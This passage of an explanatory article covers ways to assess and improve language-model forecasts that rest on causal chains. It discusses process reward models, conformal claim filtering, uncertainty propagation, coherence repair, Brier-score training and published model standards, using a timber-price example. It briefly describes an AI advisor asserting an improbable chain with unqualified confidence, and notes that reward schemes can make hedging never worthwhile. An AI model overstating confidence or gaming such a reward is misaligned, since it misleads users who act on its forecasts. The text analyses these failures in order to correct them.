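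ProcessBench tests such scorers on mathematical solutions in which experts have marked the first error. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, the main score combines a, the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer finds the first error, with b, the share of correct solutions that it accepts:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

A scorer that finds 60% of the first errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions gets 0.72, while one that accepts everything gets 0. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites ProcessBench's finding that several process reward models did not generalise well to harder problems. Business advice is further from these models' training than harder mathematics is, so developers shouldn't assume that the models work on business advice.

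Unlike a step in a mathematical solution, the timber story's claim that "the authorities will cut logging quotas" is not yet true or false, and it doesn't follow with certainty from a severe fire season. Marking it +1 would treat a plausible event as an established one, while a scorer that marked it −1 would reject almost every forecast, including good ones. For causal chains, developers would need to train a scorer to estimate the probability of each link, using data on what happened after similar events. In the timber case, it should put the probability that the story has failed at 50% after the first step, 80% after the second and 98.8% by the end.

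### Removing claims to reach a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn rough confidence scores into a guarantee. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024. In their method, a model splits an answer into separate claims and generates five alternative answers to the same question. The more often a claim appears in the alternatives, the higher its confidence score.

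People then check the claims in a set of sample answers. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct. To guarantee 90% reliability from 100 sample answers, they sort the 100 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 91st, because 101 × 0.9 rounds up to 91. In each new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off. At least 90% of new answers should then contain no false claims, if the new questions come from the same source as the samples. The guarantee covers answers on average, so a particular answer may still contain false claims.

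This method judges each claim separately, so it can delete a step that another step depends on. In a problem about points on a straight line, it deleted the second step of a solution but kept the third, which referred to the second. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o identify which claims each claim depends on. Their method keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim relies on. They count an answer as correct only if each claim follows from the question, accepted knowledge or the claims before it.

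On competition mathematics problems, the newer filter reached 90% reliability while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. It sometimes deleted the conclusion, and at the 90% setting only 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final answer. The filtered text still helped as a starting point. When the researchers used the strictest setting and asked the model to fill in the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% using the older filter.

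GPT-4o struggled to map longer answers with many claims, which is a serious weakness for long chains. Its maps of biographies made no sense and contained loops. The minimum guarantee holds even if the maps are poor, as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which applies the approach to scientific text, also notes in its proof. But a poor map can make the filter delete good claims. The guarantee also depends on the people who check the samples, since they decide what counts as true and which claims follow from others.

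If a prediction counted as correct only when the event happened, a filter that worked well at the 90% setting would usually delete the entire timber story, because even the fires have only a 50% chance. It could keep a weaker claim, such as "quota cuts are more likely after a severe fire season". The firm would get a more reliable answer, but still no probability for the price rise.

### Carrying uncertainty from one step to the next

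An agent's early findings become inputs to its later steps. Suppose the agent finds that Canadian authorities cut quotas after 4 of 10 severe fire seasons. If it passes on only the figure 0.4, the later steps treat that figure as if it came from 400 of 1,000 seasons. Uncertainty propagation methods also pass on a range, so the final answer reflects how weak the early evidence was.

The agent can do this by simulation, drawing a possible value for each link, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. If all values seemed equally plausible beforehand, 4 cuts in 10 seasons give a 90% range of about 0.20 to 0.65 for the quota link. With the other four links fixed, the probability of the whole chain lies between 0.6% and 2.0%. The firm can see that more research on quotas would not make the fire story likely.

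The result depends on whether the errors are related. If each of the five link estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2^√5) when the errors are independent and about 2.5 (1.2⁵) when they all go in the same direction. A simulation that assumes independence will therefore give too narrow a range for a model that overrates every plausible step.

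Propagating uncertainty also can't reveal an error that the agent has no reason to suspect. For example, Will Larson's incident tool returned only about half of the relevant records, and an agent using those records could have calculated a narrow range around the wrong figure.

These methods check different things, and only some of them judge whether a claim is true:

| Method | What it judges |
|---|---|
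| Process reward model | Truth and validity, in the opinion of another model |
| Conformal filter for separate claims | Truth, based on samples that people have checked |
| Conformal filter for dependent steps | Truth and validity, based on samples that people have checked |
| Uncertainty propagation | Neither; it calculates how far doubts about the inputs affect the result |
| Log ratio and chain above endpoint | Only whether the model's probabilities fit together |
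| Scores on resolved questions | Accuracy of the probabilities, based on what happened |

### Repairing forecasts that contradict one another

The simplest way to repair incoherent forecasts is to move them to the nearest coherent figures. If an advisor gives a 6% chance to a price rise and a 10% chance to "a shortage and a price rise", the nearest coherent answer is 8% for both. If prices then don't rise, the total squared error for the two forecasts falls from 0.0136 to 0.0128, but the error for the price rise, the forecast the firm cares about, grows from 0.0036 to 0.0064. If the 6% came from 40 years of prices and the 10% from a good story, the advisor should have lowered the second figure and kept the first at 6%.

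When forecasts contradict each other, the probabilities alone don't show which one has better support, but the reasoning behind them may. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use that reasoning to correct the inconsistency. For each forecasting question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a group of related ones, including the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 searches for news and forecasts every question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts and reasoning in the group and revises each probability.

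The researchers trained the smaller model on older ForecastBench questions and tested it on 1,587 that the tournament released between May and July 2026. The table compares its results with those of some simpler repairs. Negative figures are improvements.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that alternatives add up to 100% | Change in violations of the rule for events that imply one another |
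|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent figures | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Without the forecaster's reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, which supports the idea that the reasoning helps the model decide which figure to change. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, so coherence alone is a poor target. Paleka and colleagues had a similar problem with their own repair, which didn't carry over to consistency checks it didn't target. Averaging ten forecasts achieves much of the accuracy gain without any training, but leaves about half of the inconsistency.

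Yuan and colleagues' method handles only three kinds of logical relation and small groups of questions. One of those relations covers the error of rating a chain as more probable than its endpoint, because the chain implies the endpoint. None of them checks a chain's probability against the product of its links, so an advisor could still give the chain 5% and the endpoint 6% when the links multiply to 1.2%. The researchers suggest extending the method to other relations.

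### Training on outcomes and coherence

Developers can also change the forecaster itself by rewarding it for low Brier scores on questions that have resolved. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the model states q. Its expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the second is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best, on average, by stating the true probability. But if the reward counts only right and wrong answers, a model that thinks a price rise has a 6% chance has no reason to say "6%" instead of "no".

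Developers can calculate a reward for coherence without waiting for outcomes. But coherent forecasts can be wrong, so Yuan and colleagues trained their model on a roughly equal mixture of Brier score, penalties for inconsistency and a penalty for moving far from the original forecast. They calculated the Brier score only on the original questions because they did not directly observe outcomes for most of the related ones.

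Causal chains make this harder. Training only on endpoints could teach an advisor to forecast price rises well while still explaining them with unlikely stories. Training on each link is limited by the same shortage of usable cases as scoring the links. Replayed simulations could supply more cases, if skill at forecasting simulations carries over to timber markets.

### What developers ask of their models

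OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards for how their models should handle uncertainty. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model should mention uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. The document lists predictions and historical counterfactuals among the subjects that call for this. In an example about why one company wants to buy another, the model may report possible reasons and say that neither company has confirmed them, but it shouldn't state one as fact. The timber answer would clearly fall short because it predicts a 40% rise without qualification and tells the user to buy now.

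The same version tells the model to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Ordinary language is easier to read, but it leaves out the figures a reader needs to spot an improbable chain. "Might" can describe each of the five timber events and also the whole story, which is less likely than any one of them. Developers of advisory products can override this default, which would make sense when advice depends on several uncertain events.

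The Model Spec also ranks outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that models should still express uncertainty, which matters if developers turn the ranking into a training reward. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the model is right with probability p. A confident answer then scores 4p on average, a hedged one 1 + 2p and no answer 2. Answering confidently is best when p is above 50% and not answering is best when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is best between 50% and 83%. The Model Spec gives no such numbers, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how a model should behave.

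The Model Spec says the model should not let a user's logic, or its own earlier messages, change how it interprets higher-level rules. This protects the rules from persuasive arguments but doesn't tell the model to doubt a long forecast.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey no more or less confidence than it has. It also warns that moral reasoning can seem valid at each step and still go wrong. If Claude reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with basic values most people share, it should treat that as a strong sign that its reasoning has failed. It should also keep to a few absolute prohibitions even when an argument for breaking them seems compelling. These warnings concern Claude's own conduct. A forecast of timber prices doesn't conflict with anyone's basic values, so only the request for calibration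 applies to it.

OpenAI has since revised its document with an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The clarification about premises could help when a user's question assumes a doubtful story, as in "How much timber should I buy before the Canadian quota cuts?"

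### Whether written standards change behaviour

OpenAI acknowledged in the October version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering all the parts of the document that concern text. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

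Newer models appear to follow the document better, but these figures don't show that its section on uncertainty caused the change. The models differ in many other ways, and Guo and Wolfe expected some increase because the document had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, and the overall rates cover areas such as tone and safety as well as uncertainty. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found consistent gaps between developers' written guidelines and their models' behaviour.

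A developer could get more direct evidence by running the proposed test twice on the same model, with and without an instruction about causal chains. The instruction might say, "If your advice depends on several uncertain events, give the probability of the outcome by any route, and say how much of it depends on your story." In earlier experiments with forecasting prompts, several sensible-sounding instructions made forecasts worse, which is a reason to test such wording before adopting it. If the instruction lowers the log ratio but worsens the Brier score on resolved questions, it has made the model's figures more consistent but less accurate, and the developer should drop it.
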